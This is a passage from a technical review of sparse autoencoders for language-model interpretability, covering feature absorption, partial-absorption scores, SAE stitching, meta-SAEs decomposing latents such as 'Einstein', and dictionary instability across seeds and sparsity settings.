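Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues trained a batch TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of activations per input on average and has no L1 term. The data had twelve features. The parent was present 40% of the time and the child in 60% of those cases, while the other ten features each occurred 15% of the time. Inputs contained $0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14$ features on average, but the autoencoder could use an average of only two latents per input. Full absorption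 reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within that limit. The autoencoder learned a clear absorption pattern.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption produces a mismatch between encoder and decoder weights. The parent latent's encoder contains the child feature's direction with a minus sign, which keeps the latent from firing when the child feature is present, while its decoder contains only the parent feature's direction. The child latent's encoder contains only the child feature's direction, but its decoder contains both directions. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could help detect absorption and even recover the hierarchy of features behind it, although they caution that encoder and decoder may differ for other reasons.

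The mismatch also suggests a remedy, which is to make each latent use the same weights for encoding and decoding. With tied weights, the parent's latent can't have a negative child component in its encoder without also subtracting the child's direction from the reconstruction whenever it fires. On the synthetic data with four features, an autoencoder with tied weights recovers parent and child exactly, with no absorption. It also recovers them when ten features share nine dimensions and therefore overlap, though the reconstruction is then imperfect.

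These results come from toy models with a handful of features. In a language model, where thousands of directions overlap, a separate encoder helps tell similar directions apart, so tied weights would probably reduce accuracy more there. Other architectures address the problem through the training loss, and their results are discussed with the evidence on hierarchies.

### Measuring absorption in language models

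The "short" case concerns one word in one dictionary. To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for first letters. They start with the main latents for a letter, meaning the one that a sparse probe selects, plus any that count as feature splits. They then collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. For each of these tokens they estimate the effect of ablating each latent and count an absorption if two things are true of the latent with the largest effect:

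- its cosine similarity with the probe direction is above 0.025;
- its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the effect of any other latent.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Uppercase and lowercase latents both count as main latents, so harmless splits do not raise the rate.

Chanin and colleagues chose both thresholds by inspecting examples. They report that any similarity threshold between 0 and 0.05 works about equally well, since absorbing latents typically have a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15, and that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would also work. The rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption, where a main latent still fires weakly, and cases where several latents share the general direction.

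The absorption metric also stops working partway through the model. At around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the model copies the first-letter information from the word to the end of the prompt, where it produces its answer. After that, ablating anything at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer. Chanin and colleagues therefore report rates only up to layer 17. They think absorption continues in later layers, but they can't confirm this with the metric.

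Within those limits, they found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and autoencoders they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate varies a lot from letter to letter and shows no obvious pattern across layers.

The absorption rate is higher in wider and in sparser dictionaries. Both trends are consistent with the proof. A wider dictionary has more latents for specific words, any of which could absorb a general feature. Each absorption also reduces the loss more when the sparsity penalty is stronger.

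Reducing sparsity doesn't simply solve the problem, because raising L0 tends to increase the recall of the best latent for a letter but lower its precision. No Gemma Scope dictionary had a single latent that matched the linear probe. The L0 that best balances precision and recall also differs between letters, and for a rare letter like "z" it was the lowest available.

### A score for partial absorption

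Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, replaced the ablation step with a measurement that works at every layer. They project the activation vector onto the probe's direction, which shows how much of the general property it contains, and then work out how much of this comes from the main latents and how much from others. If the main latents account for less than the full projection, the score for that token is

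$$\frac{\text{contribution of other latents}}{\text{contribution of other latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

and otherwise it is 0. The dictionary's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the projection is 10, the main latent contributes 6, and two others contribute 3 and 1. The new score is 0.4, while the earlier rate would count nothing because the main latent is active. On a token like "short", where the main latent is silent, the new score is 1.

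The definition sets thresholds for how similar to the probe an absorbing latent must be and how much it must contribute, but at the published settings these exclude nothing, so any other latent with a positive projection counts. If a main latent fires a little too weakly, as tends to happen in L1 autoencoders, and many unrelated latents overlap slightly with the probe direction, the score rises even without a real absorber like latent 1085. The score is therefore better suited to comparing dictionaries than to estimating how many instances a latent misses.

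*SAEBench* covers more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On Gemma 2 2B, absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. A higher L0 reduced it. Every autoencoder was trained on the same 500 million tokens, so larger dictionaries had less training data per latent, which might explain some of the effect of width. The patterns were substantially different for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to its weaker representation of things like spelling.

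*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a stricter definition that brings the score closer to the original idea. It counts "full absorption" only if all main latents are essentially at zero and one other latent explains at least 40% of the projection. It reports this alongside an average score, for families of concepts as well as first letters.

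Absorption rates from different papers are therefore not interchangeable, and sometimes even the word "absorption" has a different meaning. In *HiPACE* (2026), absorption occurs when a dictionary uses its capacity for a shared fruit direction instead of separate directions for apples, bananas and pears. This is nearly the reverse of the "short" case, because in *HiPACE* the specific features lose their latents.

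### Low sensitivity beyond spelling

First letters are convenient because anyone can label every token, but most latents have no list of the instances on which they should fire. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) generate new instances instead. They collect 15 passages that activate a latent and have GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them, without giving it a label for the latent. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

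They applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new texts, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Most latents did well, though, and these figures are for one dictionary.

Sensitivity also fell with dictionary size, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. At a given size, sensitivity was higher when more latents were active per input. Both trends match those for absorption. The decline with size also appeared in all seven designs from *SAEBench*, including Matryoshka.

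Tian and colleagues could only test latents that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fired on shortened versions of their own examples. This excluded 51% of latents in the smaller dictionary and 79% in the larger one. The excluded latents are rarer or depend on longer contexts, so the averages cover only the easier latents in each dictionary, and a smaller share of the larger dictionary.

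The method also assumes that the new texts are instances of whatever the latent responds to. In a blind check, human raters compared 62 texts on which a latent had failed to fire with passages that did activate it. They judged 79% of the texts indistinguishable from those passages, against 83% for real activating passages. This is good evidence that the generated texts are not just bad copies. But a latent may respond to a narrower pattern than a person would notice. The latent for base64 strings that encode ASCII text would fail to fire on most newly written base64, and a rater who didn't decode the strings would see nothing wrong with them. A low score can therefore mean that the latent misses texts it should fire on, or that it follows a fine distinction nobody has spotted.

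Not every gap in a latent's firing is due to absorption. Tian and colleagues treat absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity, one with a known cause, and their test doesn't check whether a more specific latent fires in place of the silent one. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that when an adjective was added to a prompt, some active latents stopped firing. Absorption would explain this if the longer phrase activated a more specific latent that replaced a general one. But Matryoshka autoencoders, which were designed to reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way. The paper also questions whether interference between overlapping directions is enough to explain the losses, so part of the cause remains unknown.

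### Gaps and fine distinctions

Dorrell regards absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". This seems right as an account of the training loss, because in both cases training replaces latents that fire together with latents that fire on separate inputs.

For anyone who reads the dictionary, the two results are different. The latents for uppercase and lowercase "L" each follow a rule that a person could state and check without the dictionary. Latent 6510 fires on words that start with "S" except for those whose own latents have absorbed the letter. If $G$ is the set of all tokens starting with "S" and $C_1, \dots, C_m$ are the sets that the absorbing latents cover, 6510 fires at best on

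$$G \setminus (C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_m).$$

The exceptions depend on which words happened to get their own latents, not on their spelling, so they can change when researchers train another dictionary on the same model. People usually label a latent by looking at passages where it fires. This won't reveal the exceptions, because the words it fires on all start with "S".

Repairing the gap is also harder than recombining the two kinds of "L". Adding 1085 to 6510 restores "short", but a reader would still have to find every other absorbing latent, and their labels are about particular words. Ablating 1085 to remove the letter would also remove whatever else it contributes about the word "short". Chanin and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a word's first letter and switching on the latent for another letter. In the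 best dictionaries this often worked on average, but some tokens changed completely and others not at all. Absorption would produce that pattern, although they didn't trace each case to absorption.

Absorption leaves gaps where a latent doesn't fire on inputs that fit its label, so a reader can wrongly conclude that the feature is absent. A narrow latent with an accurate label doesn't cause this mistake. If the latent for lowercase "l" doesn't fire, a reader knows that the token may still start with an uppercase "L". Gaps matter most when researchers use a latent as a monitor. Suppose a latent seems to fire on deceptive text, but a separate latent for a common type of deception has absorbed the general direction. The monitor wouldn't fire on that type, and its label would give no hint of the gap.

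## The search for unique, complete and atomic units

Splitting and absorption would matter less if they were faults of particular dictionaries. At some size, a dictionary might have neither gaps nor needless splits, and its entries could then be the model's own units. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about true features suggests this possibility. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues looked for such a size in two small models and did not find one (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025).

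"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that there is only one such set, complete means that it contains every feature needed, and atomic means that no unit in it divides into smaller ones. The chemical elements are canonical units for chemistry because there is one periodic table, it covers every ordinary substance, and no chemical reaction breaks an element into simpler ones.

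### Stitching one dictionary into another

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes. They trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The smallest has 768 latents, and each of the others has twice as many as the one before, up to 98,304. They also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

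Their method, SAE stitching, relies on the fact that a reconstruction is a sum with one term per active latent. Terms from two dictionaries can therefore go into the same sum. If $S$ is the set of latents kept from the small dictionary and $L$ the set taken from the large one, the stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{j \in L} f'_j\,\mathbf{d}'_j,$$

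where $\mathbf{b}$ is a weighted average of the two offsets, which are almost identical anyway.

One way to compare a small dictionary with a larger one is to add a single latent from the large one to the small one and measure how the squared reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the new latent supplies something the small dictionary left out. If it rises, the small dictionary already had that content and the sum now includes it twice. For example, if the small dictionary correctly adds 3 units of a "French" direction, a second latent for French would bring the total to about 6.

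Testing every combination of latents this way would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues instead compare each latent's decoder direction in the large dictionary with the most similar one in the small dictionary. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma), they call the latent novel, and otherwise they call it a reconstruction latent.

They then turn the small dictionary into the large one in two stages. First they add the novel latents one by one, which raises L0 because more latents are active. Then they link every reconstruction latent to the small-dictionary latents it resembles and swap each linked group as a whole. Nearly all of these swaps lower L0, so the large dictionary describes much the same content with fewer active latents. In GPT-2 they did this four times in a row, going from 768 latents to 12,288.

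One novel latent in the 1,536-entry dictionary fires on the phrase "make sure". No direction in the 768-entry dictionary has a cosine similarity with it above about 0.35. The smaller dictionary's average error is 0.59 higher when this latent is active than when it is inactive, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary's error rises more because it has no entry for the phrase.

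Of the 1,536 latents, 657 are novel by this definition. Adding all 657 to the small dictionary lowers its error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two dictionaries.

### How far to trust the threshold

In an earlier post on stitching, Bussmann and Leask called the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary and reported how well it predicts the effect of adding each latent. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 lowered the reconstruction error, so the "novel" label is reliable. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 raised the error, but the other 281, about a third, lowered it. Part of that improvement may not come from new content, because the L1 penalty in these autoencoders makes activations too small, and a near-duplicate latent can make up some of the shortfall.

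The threshold for Gemma is lower because Leask and colleagues set both values after looking at the data. A latent whose best match is 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma, so the shares of novel latents in the two models are not comparable.

The conclusion that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete still holds, because it rests on the fall in error. But stitching tests only the smaller of two dictionaries, so it can't show that the larger one is complete. Across the GPT-2 series the error fell with every doubling of dictionary size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so there is no sign that the largest dictionary is complete either. Some of the remaining error must come from using only about 44 active latents per token, so we can't tell from the error alone how many features are still missing.

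### Blue squares

Larger dictionaries also contained reconstruction latents that resembled several small-dictionary latents. Splitting doesn't explain these, because a latent produced by splitting should have only one parent in the smaller dictionary.

Leask and colleagues use a toy case to explain why a larger dictionary may have latents for combinations of concepts. Suppose a model separately represents three colors (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary with six latents can have one for each color and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. If the six directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the total activation for a blue square is 2 with six latents and $\sqrt{2} \approx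 1.41$ with nine. The sparsity penalty therefore favors the larger dictionary, which has no latent for blue alone.

This is feature composition, which also produced the latent for French texts about dogs. The nine latents add no information to the six, whereas the narrower base64 latents for letters and digits captured a distinction that the broad one had lost. Ten colors and ten shapes would need 20 latents if represented separately and 100 if each combination had its own.

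The "blue square" latent fires only on blue squares, so it is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one coherent thing, but it isn't atomic. Much of the early enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders was about monosemanticity, which is easy to mistake for atomicity.

The toy case also shows a weakness in the similarity threshold. The "blue square" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square", just enough for it to count as a reconstruction latent. With a third independent property, such as size, the similarity with each part falls to 0.58. A "large blue square" latent would then count as novel, although the small dictionary already contained all of it. Measuring the error would reveal the mistake, because adding this latent would count the same content twice and raise the error. The 29 novel latents that raised the error may include cases like this.

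### Decomposing "Einstein"

To find out whether real latents are merged in this way, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one. Its inputs are not activation vectors but the decoder directions of the dictionary with 49,152 latents. They call it a meta-SAE and its entries meta-latents. It approximates each direction as

$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \mathbf{b}' + \sum_k g_{ik}\,\mathbf{m}_k,$$

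where $\mathbf{m}_k$ is the direction of meta-latent $k$ and $g_{ik}$ is its activation on latent $i$. There are 2,304 meta-latents, and on average about four are active for each latent. Since the meta-SAE is about a twentieth of the size of the dictionary, it can't simply copy it and has to find directions that many latents share.

The results often make sense. These are three of the decompositions that Leask and colleagues report, with labels that a language model wrote and people shortened:

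| Latent | Active meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | famous people; science and scientists; words starting with a capital E; German; electricity; space and astronomy |
| Rugby | sports leagues; sports activities; Ireland; words starting with R; actions and activities in general |
| Android operating system | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

To test whether such decompositions are informative in general, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the labels of the meta-latents active on a latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

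This result is clear, but the test was easy because the four wrong descriptions belonged to random latents. Anyone who had read "science", "German" and "famous people" could rule out most of them at once. Choosing between Einstein, Max Planck and Werner Heisenberg would have been much harder. The test also isn't fully independent, because a meta-latent's label comes from the descriptions of all the latents on which it is active, including the one to be guessed. This probably helped only a little, since each meta-latent is active on about 85 latents on average (49,152 latents with about four active meta-latents each, spread over 2,304 meta-latents).

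The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder, its reconstructions became only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in large dictionaries are compositions of latents in smaller ones.

### Whether the model composes "Einstein"

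A second dictionary can partly describe the Einstein direction in terms of a few directions, such as "scientist", "German" and "famous", that it shares with other latents. This does not establish that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein by adding up those concepts.

The shared directions reflect real structure. The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, which have 768 dimensions each. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector of that size, and training on random vectors would raise this figure only modestly. The shared directions also resemble those that an autoencoder finds when trained on the model's activations, so they aren't peculiar to the second dictionary.

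But 45% of the variance remains unexplained. If four meta-latents contribute equally and are perpendicular, each explains about 14%, less than the unexplained part. That part could be a component unique to Einstein, or a mixture of further components that the meta-SAE was too small to include. The distinction matters because "famous German scientist" also describes Planck, and the model must represent the difference between Einstein and Planck somewhere.

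By the same arithmetic, a latent can be both novel and composed. With a 14% share, each component has a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with the latent, well below the threshold for a reconstruction latent. For example, the small dictionary had no latent for "make sure" but had some of its components. According to Bussmann and Leask, the nearest neighbors of the "make sure" latent in the small dictionary are latents for "suggest" and "note", for "surely" and "probably", and for "protect" and "security", with similarities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30. If these three are perpendicular, together they account for about 30% of its direction.

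Whether a latent looks atomic also depends on the size of the meta-SAE. A meta-SAE with as many entries as the dictionary could give every latent its own meta-latent, and then "Einstein" would look atomic. In a smaller one, more latents have to share each meta-latent. So there is no more reason to consider a meta-latent for "science and scientists" a true atom than an entry in any other small dictionary, and a further autoencoder could presumably decompose it too.

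Another reason for doubt is that some meta-latents look like associations from the training text rather than parts of the concept. Those for Android include Californian cities, which are not part of what an Android phone is, though Google, which develops Android, has its headquarters in one. Those for Einstein include electricity, which is not what he is mainly known for. A direction can contain an association without the model having built the concept from it, just as a person can think of California on hearing "Android" without defining Android as Californian.

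Geometry alone can't show whether a model represents color and shape separately. A different model could have nine separate features for the nine colored shapes and never represent color or shape by itself. In that model, "blue square" and "blue circle" might have similar directions because they lead to similar next words, which is the reason Bricken and colleagues gave for tight clusters. The nine directions could then be exactly those of the first model, and a meta-SAE would find the same six meta-latents in both.

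*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that if two features always occur together, no dictionary training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Einstein is a one-sided case, because German scientists appear in text without him, but whatever is specific to Einstein presumably never appears without the German and scientific parts. A single Einstein feature that happens to lie near "German" therefore fits the activations as well as a sum of German, scientific and Einstein-specific parts. The meta-SAE produces the sum because its design favors a few shared directions, and that preference is an assumption about the model.

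Interventions provide better evidence. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the latent for "short", they found that the model relied on the general "starts with S" direction inside it. So in at least one case, a component of a specific latent has its own effect on the model's output. The "words starting with a capital E" component of the Einstein latent looks similar. An equivalent test for "German" would remove only that component and check whether the model changes its answers about Einstein's nationality but not about his profession.

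I think the evidence supports the claim that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic, meaning that they contain directions that also occur elsewhere, but not the claim that they are just sums of those directions.

### Training latents that resist decomposition

If compositions were purely a product of the sparsity penalty, a different training loss should remove them at little cost. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried this by training the dictionary and the meta-SAE together. The dictionary pays an extra penalty for each decoder direction that the meta-SAE can reconstruct well:

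$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the direction, and $\sigma$ sets how close the reconstruction must be for the penalty to be large. A direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs exactly gets the maximum penalty of 1. Meanwhile, the meta-SAE keeps learning to reconstruct the dictionary's current directions.

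On layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents, the best setting reduced the average correlation between the firing of two latents by 7.5%. The score on an automated interpretability test, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.230 to 0.248. These are small gains, and only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their closest counterpart in an ordinary dictionary. The squared error was 9.3% higher. When Levinson made the new penalty about three times as heavy, the error rose by between 13% and 20% and the latents became more correlated. He thinks too strong a penalty pushes directions apart even where the data share structure.

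Levinson's examples also differ from the Einstein case. In the ordinary dictionary, one latent fires on "too" in both of its senses, while the new dictionary has separate latents for the senses "excessively" and "also". This is an improvement, but it splits an entry that covered two meanings rather than recovering a general entry from a merged one. Levinson says that an Einstein latent may still be a good use of a dictionary entry.

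### How unique the dictionaries are

Leask and colleagues say less about uniqueness. They compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of the latents in one had a match in another with a cosine similarity above 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 45 degrees between the two directions, and agreement between random seeds is far lower for some other models. Repeatability at one size would not establish uniqueness anyway, because the eight GPT-2 dictionaries are different lists for the same layer of the same model, and the training loss does not identify one of them as correct.

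Theory gives no general guarantee either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a sparse description is not generally unique unless the dictionary satisfies certain conditions, such as low mutual coherence, meaning that no two directions in the dictionary are very similar. Whether trained autoencoders meet such conditions is not well understood. They seem less likely to when many latents share a component, as a latent for Einstein shares "scientist" with latents for other scientists. Even with a fixed dictionary, the simple encoder of a sparse autoencoder may be too weak to find the solution the theory describes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) has a uniqueness theorem, which belongs with the evidence for features that persist as dictionaries grow.

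### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. Small dictionaries miss features, large ones merge them, and a dictionary of intermediate size can miss rare features while merging common ones. Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers try several sizes and use the one that works best for their task.

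They don't recommend a particular dictionary size, and their tests show why. They trained probes that each used a single latent to predict properties such as the sentiment of a product review or the language of a text. Across eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy was complicated and varied by dataset. In another test, they ablated the latents most relevant to one category and checked whether this hurt a probe for that category without hurting probes for the others. Larger dictionaries generally did worse on this test, though not every increase in size lowered the score.

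*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* is uncertain whether unique, complete and atomic units exist at all, and suggests that other methods may be needed to find them. It also acknowledges that it covers only two language models and no very large dictionaries. Most of its evidence on atomicity comes from one meta-SAE trained on one dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 small. A much larger model may have richer representations of individual people and things, so general properties could explain quite a different share of its Einstein direction. The argument that the sparsity penalty causes merging does not depend on the model, but the amount of merging in practice does.

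### Atomic for a given explanation

Leask and colleagues treat a unit as either atomic or not. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, October 2026) makes this depend on the purpose of the explanation. It treats dictionary entries as a way to explain a model's behavior by assigning credit to units that people can understand. An atomic interpretable unit is one that receives credit directly, "without further decomposition within the chosen explanatory interface". Similarly, an element is atomic for chemistry, although physicists divide it into protons, neutrons and electrons. By this standard, "Einstein" could be atomic in an explanation of why a model names the author of a theory of gravity, and composite in an explanation of how it stores facts about nationality.

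From this purpose they derive five criteria for a whole dictionary:

- Each concept has only one latent (non-redundancy).
- Every concept has a latent (completeness).
- Each latent stands for only one concept (monosemanticity).
- No latent is dead.
- Only a few latents are active on any input, so that a person can read the explanation.

The first four criteria amount to a one-to-one match between latents and a chosen set of concepts. Whether the two latents for "L" meet them depends on that set. One latent is redundant if the concept is the letter regardless of case, but both are correct if uppercase and lowercase "L" are separate concepts. The list doesn't include uniqueness, so two dictionaries could meet all five criteria for different sets of concepts. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that nobody has an exhaustive list of concepts for language models, so they rely on indirect measurements.

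They applied these to more than 600 autoencoders, mostly for small models. They ranked latents by dominance, the average share of total activation that a latent contributes. To test the labels, they gave a language model a latent's label and three passages and had it rank the passages by how strongly the latent fired on them. The model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, where guessing would give about 17%. The difference is small but statistically significant overall, though not for two of the seven designs. The most dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, with a typical rate 1.64 times the average.

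Some of these near-duplicates are examples of what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, in which several latents add nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In a dictionary with about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In the test text they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Adding either direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active raised the probability of the same target word by a similar amount in most prompts.

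This complicates the matching in SAE stitching, which uses decoder directions alone. Leask and colleagues had checked whether latents with similar directions fire on the same inputs, and most similar pairs in their two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries did. Still, the latents for "the" and for possessives would pass the 0.7 similarity threshold and count as versions of the same feature. They have nearly the same effect on the model's output, but someone labeling them by where they fire would give them different names.

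Zhang and Wang describe the earlier work as evidence against uniqueness, completeness and atomicity, which slightly overstates it, since little of that work concerns uniqueness. Their own results support its practical conclusion, because hundreds of dictionaries of many sizes and designs fail to meet their criteria. They don't test whether latents divide into parts, so they add no evidence about the Einstein example. They also use a different standard. Leask and colleagues ask whether a dictionary contains the model's smallest units, while Zhang and Wang ask whether it fits a set of concepts that somebody has chosen. A dictionary could fit the chosen concepts without containing the model's smallest units. Fitting them would show that the entries are useful for an explanation, not that the model itself uses those concepts.

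## How the dictionary changes with seed, sparsity, architecture and data

Even at a fixed size, a dictionary depends on the random seed, the sparsity level, the type of encoder and the sample of text used in training. The seed sets the autoencoder's starting weights.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, consider two runs with the same objective, one trained on all the activations and the other on a random fraction of them. They prove that as the data grow, the two runs converge to the same latents, apart from their order, if training gets ever closer to the lowest possible loss and only one dictionary has that loss. So when two large runs disagree, either the optimization is imperfect or several dictionaries fit equally well. Even when runs agree, their latents may be artifacts of the method, because an objective that favors wrong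 latents can lead every run to the same ones.

### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose matched latents across the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

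Only 42% of the latents were shared. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M, for nine in total. About 35% of latents appeared in only one dictionary. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each of the other eight runs, that figure would have been only about 1%. So some latents recur reliably, while others almost never do.

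Some unshared latents are interpretable, although their labels predict their firing less well on average than those of shared latents. In one run, a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases had a label that scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other run, with a similarity of 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words. Each run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run finds.

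Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss function's many local optima, meaning settings that no small change can improve. The differences would then result from imperfect optimization. But match rates don't show whether one run got stuck at a worse loss or both reached the same loss with different latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give evidence for the second explanation. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and for each latent counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar decoder direction. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs ("stable") and 10% in at most 5% ("unstable"). Their match rates are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose, probably in part because they compared only decoder directions and used smaller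 dictionaries.

Unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction. They fire less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), so Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off random sets of stable latents with switching off sets of unstable latents four times as large. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable latents also tend to have shallower labels. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their labels and 11% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively.

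Unstable latents are more repeatable as a group than individually, which is a reason not to ignore them. Those from one run occupy nearly the same part of activation space as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run describes this region with a different set of directions, just as a map of a city could use axes that run north and east or axes that follow the streets.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred in only about 25% of runs. In this case, several decompositions fit the data about equally well. The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker. Its unstable latents effectively span about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so the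 region they share is much less confined than a plane in 32 dimensions. The researchers say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

Longer training doesn't remove the instability. As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of the dictionary fell, then leveled off at about 8%.

### Dictionaries that repeat

If latents that recur across runs are more trustworthy, researchers can select for them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed about as well as an ordinary dictionary. This training also made some latents less repeatable, so the less stable directions apparently help with reconstruction.

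Another approach restricts the directions a dictionary can contain. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked with image models and required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, allowing a small deviation. Averaging over the whole dataset would take too much computation, so they first summarized it as 32,000 cluster centers. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between two dictionaries after the best pairing. On the image model DINOv2, an ordinary TopK autoencoder scored 0.54 and the new design 0.93, and both explained about 89% of the activation variance.

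An average score of around 0.5 could mean that half the concepts survive a change of seed and the other half are new, which is roughly how Fel and colleagues interpret it, but it could also mean that every latent has a half-similar partner. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest a mixture of close matches and unrelated pairs, at least in language models.

The high score may also be due to initialization. In the published code, each latent starts training at one cluster center, so runs that use the same centers have the same starting point, which a change of seed should vary.

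Some evidence suggests that the dictionaries are better as well as more repeatable. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, such as different gems, and trained dictionaries with exactly as many latents as there were kinds of object. Single latents in the new design predicted whether an object was present with 94–96% accuracy, compared with 81–83% for TopK. Outside such a test, though, nobody knows the right number of latents.

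### When too few latents can fire

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it lower damages the latents. Many researchers instead treat L0 as a matter of taste, choosing between latents that are easier to read at low L0 and better reconstruction at high L0.

In their simplest experiment, five perpendicular features each occurred 40% of the time, so an input contained two on average. One feature, A, tended to occur with each of the others. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started a second autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features all acquired some of A's direction. When A instead tended to occur without the others, those latents acquired A's direction with a minus sign.

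A small calculation shows why. Let A be present in 40% of all inputs but in 60% of those that contain another feature, B, and suppose that no latent is free to represent A. The offset $\mathbf{b}$ can supply the average amount, 0.4 units of A's direction, on every input. When B is present, the average squared error along A is then

$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.4)^2 + 0.4 \times (0 - 0.4)^2 = 0.28.$$

If B's latent adds another 0.2 units of A's direction, the total becomes 0.6 and the error falls to

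$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0 - 0.6)^2 = 0.24.$$

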